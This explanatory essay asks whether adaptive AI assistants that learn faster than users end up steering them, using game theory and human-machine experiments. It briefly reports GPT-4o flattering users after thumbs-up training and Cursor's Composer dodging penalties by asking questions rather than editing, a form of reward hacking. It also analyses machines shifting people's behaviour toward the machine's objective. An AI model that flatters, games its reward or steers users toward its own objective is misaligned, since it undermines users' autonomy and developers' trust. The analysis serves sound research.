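# Do AI assistants that learn faster than their users end up steering them?

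## What does it mean for an assistant to learn faster than its user?

An adaptive assistant is a program that changes how it responds to a person based on what that person has done before. People also adjust to their tools, so the two learn about each other at the same time, which engineers call co-adaptation. Much of the vocabulary for describing this comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The worry is that, because software can adjust in seconds while a person may need weeks, the faster learner may end up determining how both of them change.

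Suppose Ruth manages a small team and uses an assistant to draft her messages. She cuts a greeting that she finds gushing, and the next draft opens without one. Ruth changes too. She stops writing closing paragraphs because the assistant supplies them. After a month she types three words where she used to type three sentences, and after a year she may have come to like the kind of message the assistant writes. Real products are close to this. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, describes software that drafts an update for the user's manager from stored notes on how the manager likes updates written.

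### Which clocks?

Ruth's assistant can change in three places. Within a conversation, the text so far is part of the model's input, so a correction takes effect in the next reply and disappears with the conversation unless something saves it. Stored memory consists of notes about the user that the software keeps and feeds into later conversations. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, change only when somebody trains it again. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, similarly distinguishes between immediate context, the session and the long term. She adds that notes in the input can guide a model's surface behaviour but are poor at reshaping how it reasons, and that training goes deeper.

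Ruth also acts and changes on different timescales. She deletes a bad line in a second or two. Her habits, such as leaving the last paragraph to the software, form over many messages. Her preferences, meaning what she would choose if habit and convenience played no part, presumably change more slowly still. But some preferences can change quickly. Gârbacea points out that what people want from an assistant shifts with urgency and mood as well as with growing expertise, and a new deadline can make a task urgent within an afternoon.

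A learner's timescale is how long it takes to change its behaviour noticeably. An assistant has several timescales, as does a person, so whether the assistant learns "faster" depends on which of its timescales is compared with which of the user's. The assistant's context changes faster than Ruth's habits, but her immediate reactions change faster than the assistant's weights. She can respond to a new model within a minute of first using it, and the weights will not reflect her response for hours at least.

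*When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) instead makes the human the faster learner in simulations where people and machines share a sequence of decisions. The simulated person gives most weight to recent results and so swings with each new one, while the simulated machine weighs every result in its memory window equally and changes course slowly. Sen and Jakkaraju say that real AI systems do not update by equal averaging, so the human's faster learning is an assumption rather than a finding. The assumption seems fair when comparing a person's reactions with a model's weights.

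### How often deployed assistants change

AI assistants have become faster at updating what they remember about users. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts that in April 2025 a background process began compiling memory from past chats. In June 2026 the company started rolling out a stronger version, which also revises notes as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one without any input from the user. Claude's older system rebuilt its summary of a user every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Since 25 August 2026 the newer one has saved notes during the chat. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* noted that this change removes the pause at the end of a conversation,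 when a user might have decided that the exchange was not worth keeping. Users can still read, edit and delete the notes.

Weights have mostly changed a few times a year. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in the year to May 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For an update that April, the company added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and the new model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. By late Sunday night OpenAI had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old model. A developer can evidently change the rule in days when it has to. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the failure partly on relying too much on short-term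 feedback, without fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It had used ratings that recorded reactions of a few seconds to train a model that people would use for months.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains far more often. Its Tab model proposes a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts with a keypress or ignores. Cursor trains Tab with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports that Cursor took one and a half to two hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Most other providers, it says, gave users a new model only every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, a model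 that writes and edits code on request. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests for regressions and ships the result. In a live comparison, Composer's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

These gains are modest and come from coding tools, but the method doesn't seem to depend on code, and Ruth's edits would provide the same kind of accept-or-reject signal. The Composer model also learned, without its team intending it, to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. The team noticed this and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of replies with edits would have dropped steeply.

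It also matters whose behavior the model is retrained on. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so two hours of traffic is roughly 33 million requests. One programmer's habits have almost no effect in a pool that large, so the new weights reflect how people in general respond. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, used simulated users to test the opposite arrangement, in which a small model's add-on weights changed every night based on one user's reactions. In one version, the software that judged those reactions wrongly counted politely giving up as success, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training. Daily updates are therefore feasible, at least for small models, but updating quickly doesn't guarantee that the model learns what the user meant.

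### The loop as a game

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose an assistant that keeps two speeds apart on purpose. A professional's corrections go into a memory that affects outputs within hours, while the model stays as it was. Once enough corrections have piled up, a training step changes the model itself. (How many is enough, they leave to future work.)

The inner loop is the assistant's quick reaction, under a fixed rule, to what the user has just done. Ruth cuts the greeting, and the next draft has none. The outer loop is slower and changes the rule. The developer retrains the model on many users' edits, and the new version reacts to a cut greeting by shortening the whole message. Memory belongs to the inner loop as long as the rule for writing and using the notes stays the same, however long the notes last. But according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company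 may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when a data setting is on, in which case the notes become part of the outer loop too.

Engineers call the rule a policy, meaning that it assigns an action to each situation. "If she cut the last greeting, leave out the next one" is a policy. A cost function assigns a number to each combination of actions, and lower numbers are better. Ruth's might count the minutes she spends editing. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and Cursor's simplified account of Tab shows how a reward produces a policy. The model receives 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The best policy is therefore to show a suggestion exactly when p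 exceeds one quarter.

To explain the other terms, we need two players with different costs, so we will use an invented game with small numbers. Ruth writes the first h lines of each message, and the assistant adds the next a lines. Readers give each line less attention as the message gets longer, so we set the value of a line at 12 − h − a. Ruth cares about attention to her own lines, so her score is h(12 − h − a). The developer rates the assistant on its own lines in the same way, so its score is a(12 − h − a). Each player's cost is the negative of its score.

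A best response is the action that is best for one player given what the other does. If the assistant adds a lines, Ruth's best response is to write 6 − a/2, so she should write four when it adds four. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions where neither player can gain by changing only their own action. Here the equilibrium is four lines each, where Ruth scores 16. She would score 15 if she wrote three or five instead.

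In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses expecting the follower to give its best response. Suppose Ruth has noticed that the assistant always adds 6 − h/2 lines when she writes h. Her score is then h(6 − h/2), which is highest when she writes six lines and the assistant adds three. If instead the assistant adds six lines however many she writes, Ruth's best response is to write three.

| Situation | Ruth's lines | Assistant's lines | Ruth's score | Assistant's score |
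|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 6 | 0 | 36 | none |
| Nash equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Ruth leads | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Assistant leads | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |

The game leaves out the time an assistant saves, so the 36 in the first row doesn't show that a user is better off without one. The game does show the value of leading and what leading requires. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, describe the leader as holding a conjecture about the follower's policy, which is effectively a working model of how the follower will respond. Reacting quickly does not give a machine this model, and a machine that does nothing more tends to end up in the follower's row.

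### What counts as steering

When Ruth goes from six lines to three because the assistant always adds six, only her behaviour has changed. Her cost function and her beliefs about her readers are the same. Her beliefs would change if months of long drafts persuaded her that colleagues have more patience than they do, so that she used 16 instead of the correct 12. Writing alone, she would then produce eight lines instead of six. Her preferences would change if the cost function itself changed, for example because she no longer minded whose lines get the attention or had come to enjoy long messages for their own sake.

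One can try to tell these apart by switching the assistant off. If only her behaviour had changed, the six lines should come back once the habit wears off. If a belief had changed, accurate information about her readers should correct it. A change that survives both looks like a change of preference, although a stubborn habit can look the same for quite a while. Laboratory studies often avoid the problem by fixing what people want. Chasnov and colleagues, for example, told participants to make a bar on a screen as small as possible. Fixing the goal lets experimenters measure very precisely how a machine changes people's actions, but not whether it changes what they want.

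Steering means changing what a person does or wants in a direction set by the assistant's objective, compared with what would have happened without it. For Ruth, the baseline is what she would do and want now without an assistant. This may differ from last year, because she might have grown terser anyway after a promotion. Nobody can observe that baseline, so in practice researchers have to compare similar people with and without the system, or the same people before and after a change to it.

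By this definition, the assistant steers Ruth by three lines when it leads, from six to three, and even at the Nash equilibrium it steers her by two. When Ruth leads, she writes the same six lines as she would alone, though her readers have a longer message to get through. Steering also requires a change in a direction that the assistant's objective favours. If the service goes down and Ruth phones her colleagues instead, the assistant has affected what she does, but not in such a direction, so it hasn't steered her. An assistant can steer its user without anyone at the developer intending it.

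Steering in this sense is not always bad. Suppose Ruth writes in her second language and asks for help improving, and the developer rates the assistant on her progress. The assistant will change how she writes, what she believes about grammar, and quite possibly her taste in prose. She agreed to that, as anyone who hires a teacher does. Chasnov and colleagues mention a physical counterpart, assistive devices whose designers choose the machine's objective to suit the wearer's energy use or other preferences.

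Such cases seem to differ from the worrying ones in whether the person shares the objective, and whether she can see the influence and stop it. Her approval afterwards is weaker evidence than it looks. If the assistant has taught Ruth to love long messages, she will sincerely report that she is happy with it. Her informed opinion beforehand is probably a better guide, though an imperfect one, since a student cannot fully judge in advance an education that will change her taste.

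## Does the faster learner lead or follow?

In the message-writing game, Ruth scores 18 if she leads and 9 if the assistant does. The mathematics of learning at two speeds mostly implies that the slower learner can lead. A very quick learner finishes adjusting before the slow one moves again, so the slow one can count on that adjustment and choose accordingly. To lead, however, the slow learner has to judge its actions by what happens after the other side has reacted.

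### How a gap in speed separates two learners

Let h be the person's action and m the machine's, with costs c_H(h, m) and c_M(h, m). Each learner repeatedly adjusts its action to lower its own cost, and a step size sets how large each adjustment is. Suppose that in round n the person's step size is 1/n and the machine's is 1/n^0.6. Both shrink over time, so that random errors average out, but the person's shrinks faster. The person's step size is about 16% of the machine's in round 100, 2.5% in round 10,000 and 0.4% in round 1,000,000. When this ratio goes to zero, mathematicians say that the two learners are on different timescales.

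Late in the process, the machine's action can change a lot while the person's action, h, barely changes, so the machine is effectively solving a problem in which h is constant. If that problem has a single stable solution, the machine settles there, at its best response m∗(h). When the person changes h slightly, the solution shifts slightly, and the machine reaches it before h changes much more. For practical purposes she always faces a machine at m∗(h), so her cost depends only on h, and her problem is to minimise c_H(h, m∗(h)).

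Vivek Borkar proved the general result in 1997, and *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* (Leslie and Collins, 2002) restates it. The theorem covers two noisy processes that influence each other. Their step sizes must shrink at suitable rates, and the ratio of the slow process's step size to the fast one's must go to zero. For every fixed value of the slow process, the fast one must have exactly one rest point that attracts it from anywhere, and that point must not jump when the slow value changes a little. Then, with probability one, the gap between the fast process and its rest point goes to zero, and the slow process moves as if the fast one had already settled.

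To make use of this, the person needs to know how c_H(h, m∗(h)) changes as she changes h. The answer is the total derivative:

dc_H/dh = ∂c_H/∂h + (∂c_H/∂m) × (dm∗/dh)

The partial derivative ∂c_H/∂h is the effect on her cost of changing h while the machine keeps m fixed. The product after it is the effect that comes through the machine, which is how much her cost changes per unit of m times how much m changes per unit of h. The machine's cost function determines the second factor, since dm∗/dh = −(∂²c_M/∂h∂m) / (∂²c_M/∂m²).

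*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) builds a learning rule on this formula. The leader follows the total derivative, the follower follows only its own partial derivative, and the leader must learn more slowly than the follower. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, Fiez and colleagues prove that under certain stability conditions the pair converges with probability one to a Stackelberg equilibrium. This equilibrium may be local, meaning that no small change would help the leader. Ruth and her assistant are in a general-sum game, where interests partly conflict and partly coincide. There the guarantee is only that the learners converge to some stable point, which may or may not be a Stackelberg equilibrium.

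### A game small enough to solve

The experiments of Chasnov and colleagues, in which people tried to shrink a bar on a screen, used these two cost functions:

c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

c_M = m²/2 + h² − hm

The machine's partial derivative is m − h, so its best response is to copy the person by setting m = h. Her partial derivative is h − m/3 + 2/15, so her best response to a fixed m is h = m/3 − 2/15. Both conditions hold at a Nash equilibrium. Substituting m = h into hers gives h = h/3 − 2/15, so h = −0.2. The Nash equilibrium is (−0.2, −0.2), where her cost is 0.144.

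Now suppose that she counts on being copied. Replacing m by h throughout her cost function leaves

c_H(h, h) = 2h²/5 − 4h/25 + 12/125.

Its slope, 4h/5 − 4/25, is zero at h = 0.2, so the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium is (0.2, 0.2). Her cost there is 0.080, 44% lower than at the Nash point. The total derivative shows why she would leave the Nash point. The partial derivative is zero there, so she has no reason to move if she treats the machine's action as fixed. But the term for the machine's response is −0.32, so raising h would reduce her cost once the machine had responded.

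Along the line m = h, the machine's cost is h²/2, which is 0.02 at both points. Reversing the roles gives a third outcome. If the machine commits to some m on the assumption that the person will respond with h = m/3 − 2/15, its cost is lowest at m = −0.08.

| Situation | Person's action h | Machine's action m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
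| Person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine leads | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |

A machine that copies instantly can move the person from −0.2 to 0.2, and when Chasnov and colleagues sped the machine up, people's choices shifted that way. That is a large change in behaviour, but it hardly counts as steering by the machine, because the machine does equally well at both points. It does better only when it leads. To lead, it has to hold at −0.08 while the person adapts. Moving to −0.16 would be better for it at that moment, but reacting that quickly would lose the advantage of leading.

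### Changing the speeds does not move the rest points

The person's gain in this game disappears if both players follow only their own partial derivatives. In each round she then changes h by −β(h − m/3 + 2/15) and the machine changes m by −α(m − h), where β and α are their step sizes. Play comes to rest only where both brackets are zero, which is at (−0.2, −0.2) whatever the step sizes. Even if the machine copies her instantly, so that m = h, her bracket becomes 2h/3 + 2/15, which is still zero only at h = −0.2. Chasnov and colleagues note that if people in their experiment had been adapting by this kind of gradient descent, speeding up the machine would not have produced the shift.

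Suppose such a player starts at the better point, (0.2, 0.2). If the machine stayed still, lowering h to about −0.067 would cut her cost from 0.080 to 0.044, so she lowers it. By the time she has done so, the machine has copied her and her cost is 0.108. Lowering h further again looks like an improvement, and she continues until h is −0.2 and her cost is 0.144. Her cost nearly doubles even though each step was a sensible reply to the machine's position at the time.

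Leslie and Collins prove something similar for a broad class of learners. Their players keep running estimates of each action's reward and gradually shift towards the better actions, without needing to know that they are in a game. Each player learns at a different speed, and the ratio of slower to faster speeds goes to zero, as Borkar's theorem requires. If play settles, it settles at a Nash distribution, which is a Nash equilibrium with a little randomness in everyone's choices. No player gets the leader's outcome, because the slow player learns what the fast one is doing but never how it would respond if the slow player acted differently.

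In a variant of rock–paper–scissors, and in a matching-pennies game with three or more players, many standard learning rules can cycle forever. Leslie and Collins prove that play converges in these games when the players learn on separate timescales. Speed can therefore affect whether players reach a rest point, and by what path, without changing where the rest points are.

So the slow player must detect the other's reaction. The person can do this without calculus or any knowledge of the machine's cost function, by shifting h a little, waiting, and comparing her costs before and after. If the machine reacts during the wait, the comparison includes its reaction, and she has in effect measured the total derivative. A fast machine makes this easy because the wait is short. The best explanation of why a fast machine becomes a follower seems to be that the person sees the consequences of her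 choice while she is still watching for them.

Ruth could do this with her assistant. If she writes six lines and looks at the finished message, she also sees the assistant's three lines. This would be harder if the reaction came after the next retraining, because she probably wouldn't connect it with anything she had done.

### Slow partners in evolution

When a game has several rest points, speed can also decide which one the players reach, even if neither side anticipates anything. The best-known example comes from biology. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) studied mutualisms, partnerships from which both species benefit, and found that the slower-evolving species is likely to get a disproportionate share of the benefits. In an arms race, by contrast, species gain by evolving quickly, according to the Red Queen hypothesis.

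Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) describe the game behind this result in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*. It has two possible arrangements: the first species gets 2 and the second gets 1, or the reverse. If each species plays its part in the arrangement that gives it more, the parts do not match and both get 0. If each plays its part in the arrangement that gives it less, both get k.

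If both populations start in the mismatch where each gets nothing, natural selection pushes both to change. The faster one changes first, which leaves the slower one in the role with the higher payoff. If both start where each gets k, the faster one has the advantage because it moves into that role first. The slower population tends to do better when k is above 1, because more of the possible starting points then resemble the mismatch, and the faster one tends to do better when k is below 1.

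The effect is fragile. When Veller and colleagues modelled finite populations with rare mutations, generation time and mutation rate made no difference to which partner did better in this game over the long run. Weaker natural selection, which also slows evolution, helped when k was small and hurt when k was large, the reverse of the short-run pattern. In antagonistic relationships, such as that between host and parasite, faster evolution of any kind was an advantage. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that rewards between partners, or unequal payoffs, can shift the advantage from the slower species to the faster and back. There is therefore no general rule in biology that the slower partner wins, but being slow to change can work like a commitment even where nobody intends one.

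### Who leads when a company can choose its speed

A company can choose how often it updates a model, whereas a species cannot choose how fast it evolves. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies the effects of that choice. Strategic classification means making decisions about people who adapt to the decision rule. For example, a bank lends based on credit scores, and applicants open extra credit cards to improve theirs. Earlier work generally assumed that the decision-maker leads and that people respond at once. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time.

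"Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?" calls a decision-maker reactive if it updates more often than people adapt, and proactive if it updates less often. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by finding whatever gets past it. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter they studied is replaced almost as soon as they act, so they do best by sending the emails that will provoke the least damaging new filter. The paper's main theorem is that a proactive decision-maker ends up at the Stackelberg equilibrium where it leads, and a reactive one at the equilibrium where the people lead.

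The theorem relies on assumptions about how people learn. Against a proactive decision-maker, people's average loss while a model is in place must approach that of the best single response to the model. This requirement is mild, and people can often meet it by simple trial and improvement. Against a reactive decision-maker, their average loss must approach that of the best single action, counting the reaction that action would have provoked. This is stricter than the usual definition of a no-regret learner, which takes the other side's past moves as given.

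In the quadratic game, a person at the Nash point has no regret in the usual sense, because no other action would have done better against a machine playing −0.2. Under Zrnic and colleagues' assumption, she has a regret of 0.064 in every round, the difference between her loss of 0.144 and the 0.080 she would have had at the Stackelberg point. The theorem assumes that people account for the machine's reaction to them, a condition the gradient-following player failed to meet.

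One part of the result needs no such assumption. If the machine is fast enough, people are in the leader's position whether or not they choose well, and their losses match those of a leader who had chosen the same actions.

For the proactive case, Zrnic and colleagues give the decision-maker a method that requires no knowledge of people's losses. The decision-maker deploys a slightly altered model, lets people adapt, records its own loss, and uses many such trials to find which changes reduce that loss. This works but can be slow, because their bound on the average excess loss falls with the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving it takes sixteen times as many updates. The same rate holds when people make only a fixed number of adjustments per update, provided they improve steadily enough and carry on from where they left off after each update, so the gap in speed does not always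 have to be infinite. In the simulations, the faster side made 100 or 200 adjustments for each one by the slower side.

In some ordinary learning problems, the decision-maker can do better by following than by leading. One example is logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Zrnic and colleagues studied a case where people who belonged in the "no" group could alter their features, up to some limit, to look more like a "yes". They prove that both sides do at least as well when the people lead as when the decision-maker leads. In their simulations, both sides did clearly better with the people leading when the limit was 2 and 10% or 50% of people were true positives. When 90% were true positives, or when the limit was 1, the equilibrium was the same whoever led.

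Their linear regression example has an exact solution, which makes the reason easier to see. Suppose again that people can shift their features by up to 2, and scale the problem so that the true relationship has strength 1. If the decision-maker leads, the model is already fixed when people act, so they each shift by the full 2. The decision-maker expects this and gives the features little weight. People gain 0.4 in predicted outcome, and the decision-maker suffers an avoidable loss of 0.4. If the people lead, they know that a bigger shift will make the retrained model give their features less weight, so they do best by shifting only by 1. Their gain rises to 0.5, and the decision-maker's loss falls to 0.25.

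The people in this model act as a group, so its results say less about a single user. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study by Möhlmann and Zalmanson of Uber drivers, who sometimes went offline together, waited for the pricing algorithm to register a shortage, and came back when fares had risen. One driver could not have done that alone. Ruth can lead the assistant's inner loop, which responds to her personally, but her edits have almost no effect among millions of others when the developer retrains the weights. She is a follower in that outer loop unless many users act alike.

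The company, unlike its users, can also choose whether to lead or follow. Zrnic and colleagues suggest that large firms can use the tools that monitor changes in their data to estimate how quickly people adapt, and then set their own update frequency to match the role they want. On this account, a developer that retrains every few hours is reactive towards habits that take weeks to form, while one that updates a few times a year is proactive. But a developer that updates rarely still won't lead if it trains on quick reactions, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up ratings. A developer that compared versions by how people used them after adapting would have the information a leader needs, and could steer people through its outer loop even while its inner loop kept following each of them.

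### When leading does not pay

If the follower always has exactly one best response, a leader does at least as well as in the best Nash equilibrium, because it could always choose its own Nash action and get the Nash outcome. Fiez and colleagues restate this as a known result. But it only compares leading with moving at the same time, so it doesn't show whether following would be better still.

In zero-sum games, following is never worse than leading. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, so whoever shows first loses. More generally, leading is a disadvantage when an action gives the other side something to exploit, as the spam filter and the regression model do.

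Leading also fails when the other side does not follow. If the person plays 0.2 in the quadratic game and the machine stays at −0.2, her cost is 0.224, well above the 0.144 of the Nash equilibrium. If Ruth writes six lines and the assistant adds four regardless, she scores 12 instead of 16. A would-be leader therefore needs some evidence that the follower responds and the patience to wait for it to do so. Waiting may leave the leader worse off if circumstances keep changing, because the follower's reaction to last month's choice might be a poor guide to its reaction now.

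Finally, both sides may want to lead. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if people can also choose their speed, each side has a reason to slow down and make the other adjust, which in the extreme could prevent any interaction. The quadratic game has this problem because each player's cost is lower when leading than when following. If the person stays at 0.2 and the machine at −0.08, her cost is 0.173 and the machine's is 0.059, so both do worse than if neither had tried to lead.

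## What happened when people faced machines that adapt at different speeds?

To lead a fast machine, a person has to notice how it reacts to her. People who play against each other often don't seem to notice how their opponent reacts to them. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into physical tasks in which players competed for control while trying to save effort. Pairs of people mostly ended up at Nash equilibria, but a single person playing both sides, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions. Two people presumably learn at similar speeds, which would make it hard for either to tell which of the other's moves are reactions to their own.

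Chasnov and colleagues replaced one of the players with a machine and controlled how fast it adapted. In 2020, they recruited a different group of 20 people online for each of three experiments and paid each person $2 for 10 to 14 minutes. Participants moved a mouse or finger left and right to set their action, h, and a bar on the screen showed their cost. Their only instruction was to keep the bar small. They couldn't see the machine's action, m. Between trials, the software randomly swapped left and right so nobody could do well by remembering a spot on the screen.

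### Seven speeds

The first experiment used the quadratic game from the previous section, in which the machine's best response is to copy the person. Sixty times a second, the machine closed a fixed share of the gap between its action and the person's. Chasnov and colleagues tested seven shares: 0, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. At 0.3%, the machine took about four seconds to close half the gap, and at 10% it took about a tenth of a second. Each person played at each speed twice, in random order, for 40 seconds at a time.

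As the machine adapted faster, people moved from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium, where the human leads. When the machine was fixed at −0.2, their typical positions were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash prediction of −0.2. When the machine copied instantly, they were statistically indistinguishable from the Stackelberg prediction of 0.2.

The experimenters fixed the slowest machine's action at −0.2, so the Nash result shows only that people can find the lowest point of a cost function that doesn't change. It did not test a slow machine that tried to lead. The results at intermediate speeds are more informative about how people learn. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift with a simulated player that makes a small change, waits while the machine updates several times, and then compares costs. Real participants may have done something else with the same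 result, but they evidently didn't treat the machine's action as fixed.

### A machine that estimated the person's response

Copying faster does not benefit the machine in this game. In the second experiment, Chasnov and colleagues gave the machine a way to learn about the person. It now always reacted at once, following the rule m = Lh plus a constant, and started as a copier, with L = 1. Trials lasted 20 seconds and came in pairs that differed only in the constant. In effect, the machine gave the person a small push and recorded how far she moved. It then calculated which slope L would be best for it if she kept responding that way, and used that slope in the next pair. Each participant completed ten rounds.

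In theory, a person who plays perfectly against a copying machine lowers h by 0.2 for every unit by which the machine pushes m up. A lower h would reduce the machine's cost, so the machine raises its slope to 7/6. But the person benefits when m is higher, and each increase in h now raises m by more, so her best choice of h rises from 0.20 to 0.24 instead of falling. The machine measures her response again and raises its slope again, and the process settles at a slope of about 1.35, with the person at 0.28 and the machine at 0.37. Her cost falls from 0.080 to 0.060, while the machine's more than doubles, from 0.020 to 0.043.

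People followed most of this path, and by the last round they had moved clearly beyond 0.20 but not quite to 0.28. The slopes of both players' responses matched the theory. Statistical tests detected no errors in the machine's estimates of how people responded in any round, but people still gained at the machine's expense.

So learning how a person responds is not enough to steer her. This machine measured how she responded to a push under its current rule and used the result to choose a different rule, but she responded differently under the new one. A developer could make the same mistake by studying how Ruth edits today's drafts and assuming she would edit the same way after the assistant changed.

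### A machine that tested changes to its own rule

In the third experiment, the machine tested changes to the rule itself. It again started with L = 1 and reacted at once, and trials again came in pairs, but the two trials now differed in the slope. After each pair, the machine compared its typical cost in the two trials and adjusted the slope in the direction that had given the lower cost.

Suppose the first trial uses a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 1.1. If the person plays perfectly, she chooses 0.20 in the first trial, which gives the machine a cost of 0.020, and 0.23 in the second, which gives it a cost of 0.026. Because the steeper slope has the higher cost, the machine lowers its slope, to about 0.88 at the step size that Chasnov and colleagues used. The machine in the second experiment started from the same place but raised its slope.

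The slope at which this process should end follows from the person's cost function. Replacing m with Lh gives

c_H(h, Lh) = (1/2 − L/3 + 7L²/30)h² + ((10 − 22L)/75)h + 12/125.

The middle term determines which way she should move from zero. When L = 1, it is −0.16h, so moving right reduces her cost. When L = 5/11, it disappears, because 22 × 5/11 = 10. Her cost is then about 0.397h² + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0. The machine's rule then sets its action to 0 too, which makes its cost 0, the lowest that any pair of actions can give it.

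The person's cost is 0.096, which is 20% higher than when she leads and a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium. Under ordinary leadership, where the machine commits to a single action, both costs would have been higher (0.016 for the machine and 0.108 for her). Game theorists call this outcome a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium because the leader commits to a rule for reacting instead of an action.

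| What the machine does | Slope of its rule | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at −0.2 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies at once | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates the person's response | 1.35 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Tests changes to its rule | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

People came close to the last of these theoretical predictions. After nine adjustments, their actions and the machine's cost did not differ significantly from zero, although the slope was still a little above 5/11. They moved far from 0.2 on any reading of the data, but the evidence that they fully reached the prediction is weaker. The test statistics printed for this experiment fit about 10 data points better than the 20 participants described, and with 20, a remaining gap of the same size and spread would have been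 statistically significant.

Chasnov and colleagues also varied the experiment. When the machine started with a slope of 0, and so ignored the person, it still ended up at its optimum. In another version, 18 people played against machines with nine different optima, all within 0.1 of the centre in each direction, and the machines brought people to those points too. All three experiments gave similar shifts when the researchers replaced the quadratic cost functions with curves of another shape. The result doesn't seem to depend on one particular set of numbers, but in all of these games each player had only one dimension to adjust, and people could find their best response within seconds.

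### Quick reactions and slow revisions

The third machine reacted within a sixtieth of a second, faster than the person, who settled on an action within a 20-second trial. But it revised its rule more slowly than she settled on an action, only after every two trials, or 40 seconds of play.

The machine needed both its quick reaction and its slow revision of the slope. If it had stayed at 0, the person's best reply would have been −0.133, where her cost would have been 0.087. Because the machine moves when she does, her cost at −0.133 is 0.103 instead. She stays at 0 because she can see, almost at once, that leaving makes the bar grow. The slow revision is how the machine finds a useful rule for reacting. If it had changed its slope every second, each comparison would have mixed her response to the new slope with what remained of her response to the old one.

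The third machine steered people to 0, where its cost is lowest. They would have stayed near 0.2 if it had kept copying them. The machine changed which action was best for them, and at every slope people chose roughly that action.

The machine also never learned what the person wanted. It needed only its own score under two versions of its rule, after she had adapted to each. Other designs do estimate the person's goals. The robot in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* helped 20 people with a wrist movement and estimated each person's cost function as it went, and in a typical case the estimates settled within about 20 seconds. One might expect the second approach to be the more manipulative one, since it involves a model of the person's aims. But the simpler method was enough to steer people, and it resembles what software companies do when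 they compare two versions of a product and keep the one with the better numbers. (Aimed at the person's cost instead, the same procedure would work in her favour.)

A person who realised that the machine was comparing trials could in principle resist by making the slopes that hurt her look worse for the machine, accepting somewhat worse results herself in the meantime. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the machine could then reason one level higher, and so on indefinitely. They saw no sign of such resistance in their participants, who had only a few minutes, couldn't see the machine's action, and had no reason to suspect that anything was comparing trials.

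### When people can see more of their own costs

People in these experiments saw only their current cost, so they had to try another action to learn its cost. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people see more cost information. They used five adaptation speeds, from a machine that never moved to one that gave its best response immediately, and chose the costs so that the Nash equilibrium was at −0.25 and the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium was at 0.25. Each person played four 25-second trials at each speed.

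One display was a circle that grew and shrank with the person's current cost. Three groups of 30 people used it, in versions of the game where each player controlled one or two numbers. As in the earlier result, faster machines moved people from Nash towards Stackelberg, and people's costs fell while the machine's stayed about the same. On a research poster, Isa (2024) reports the same shift in simulations where the person controls 64 numbers and the machine 128. But the simulated person was programmed to test several nearby points, so the simulation shows that this way of learning can work in larger games, not that people would use it there.

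Another 30 people saw a grid of 49 dots around their cursor, each shaded to show what their cost would be at that point. They ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium, the worse of the two equilibria for them, than people who saw only the circle.

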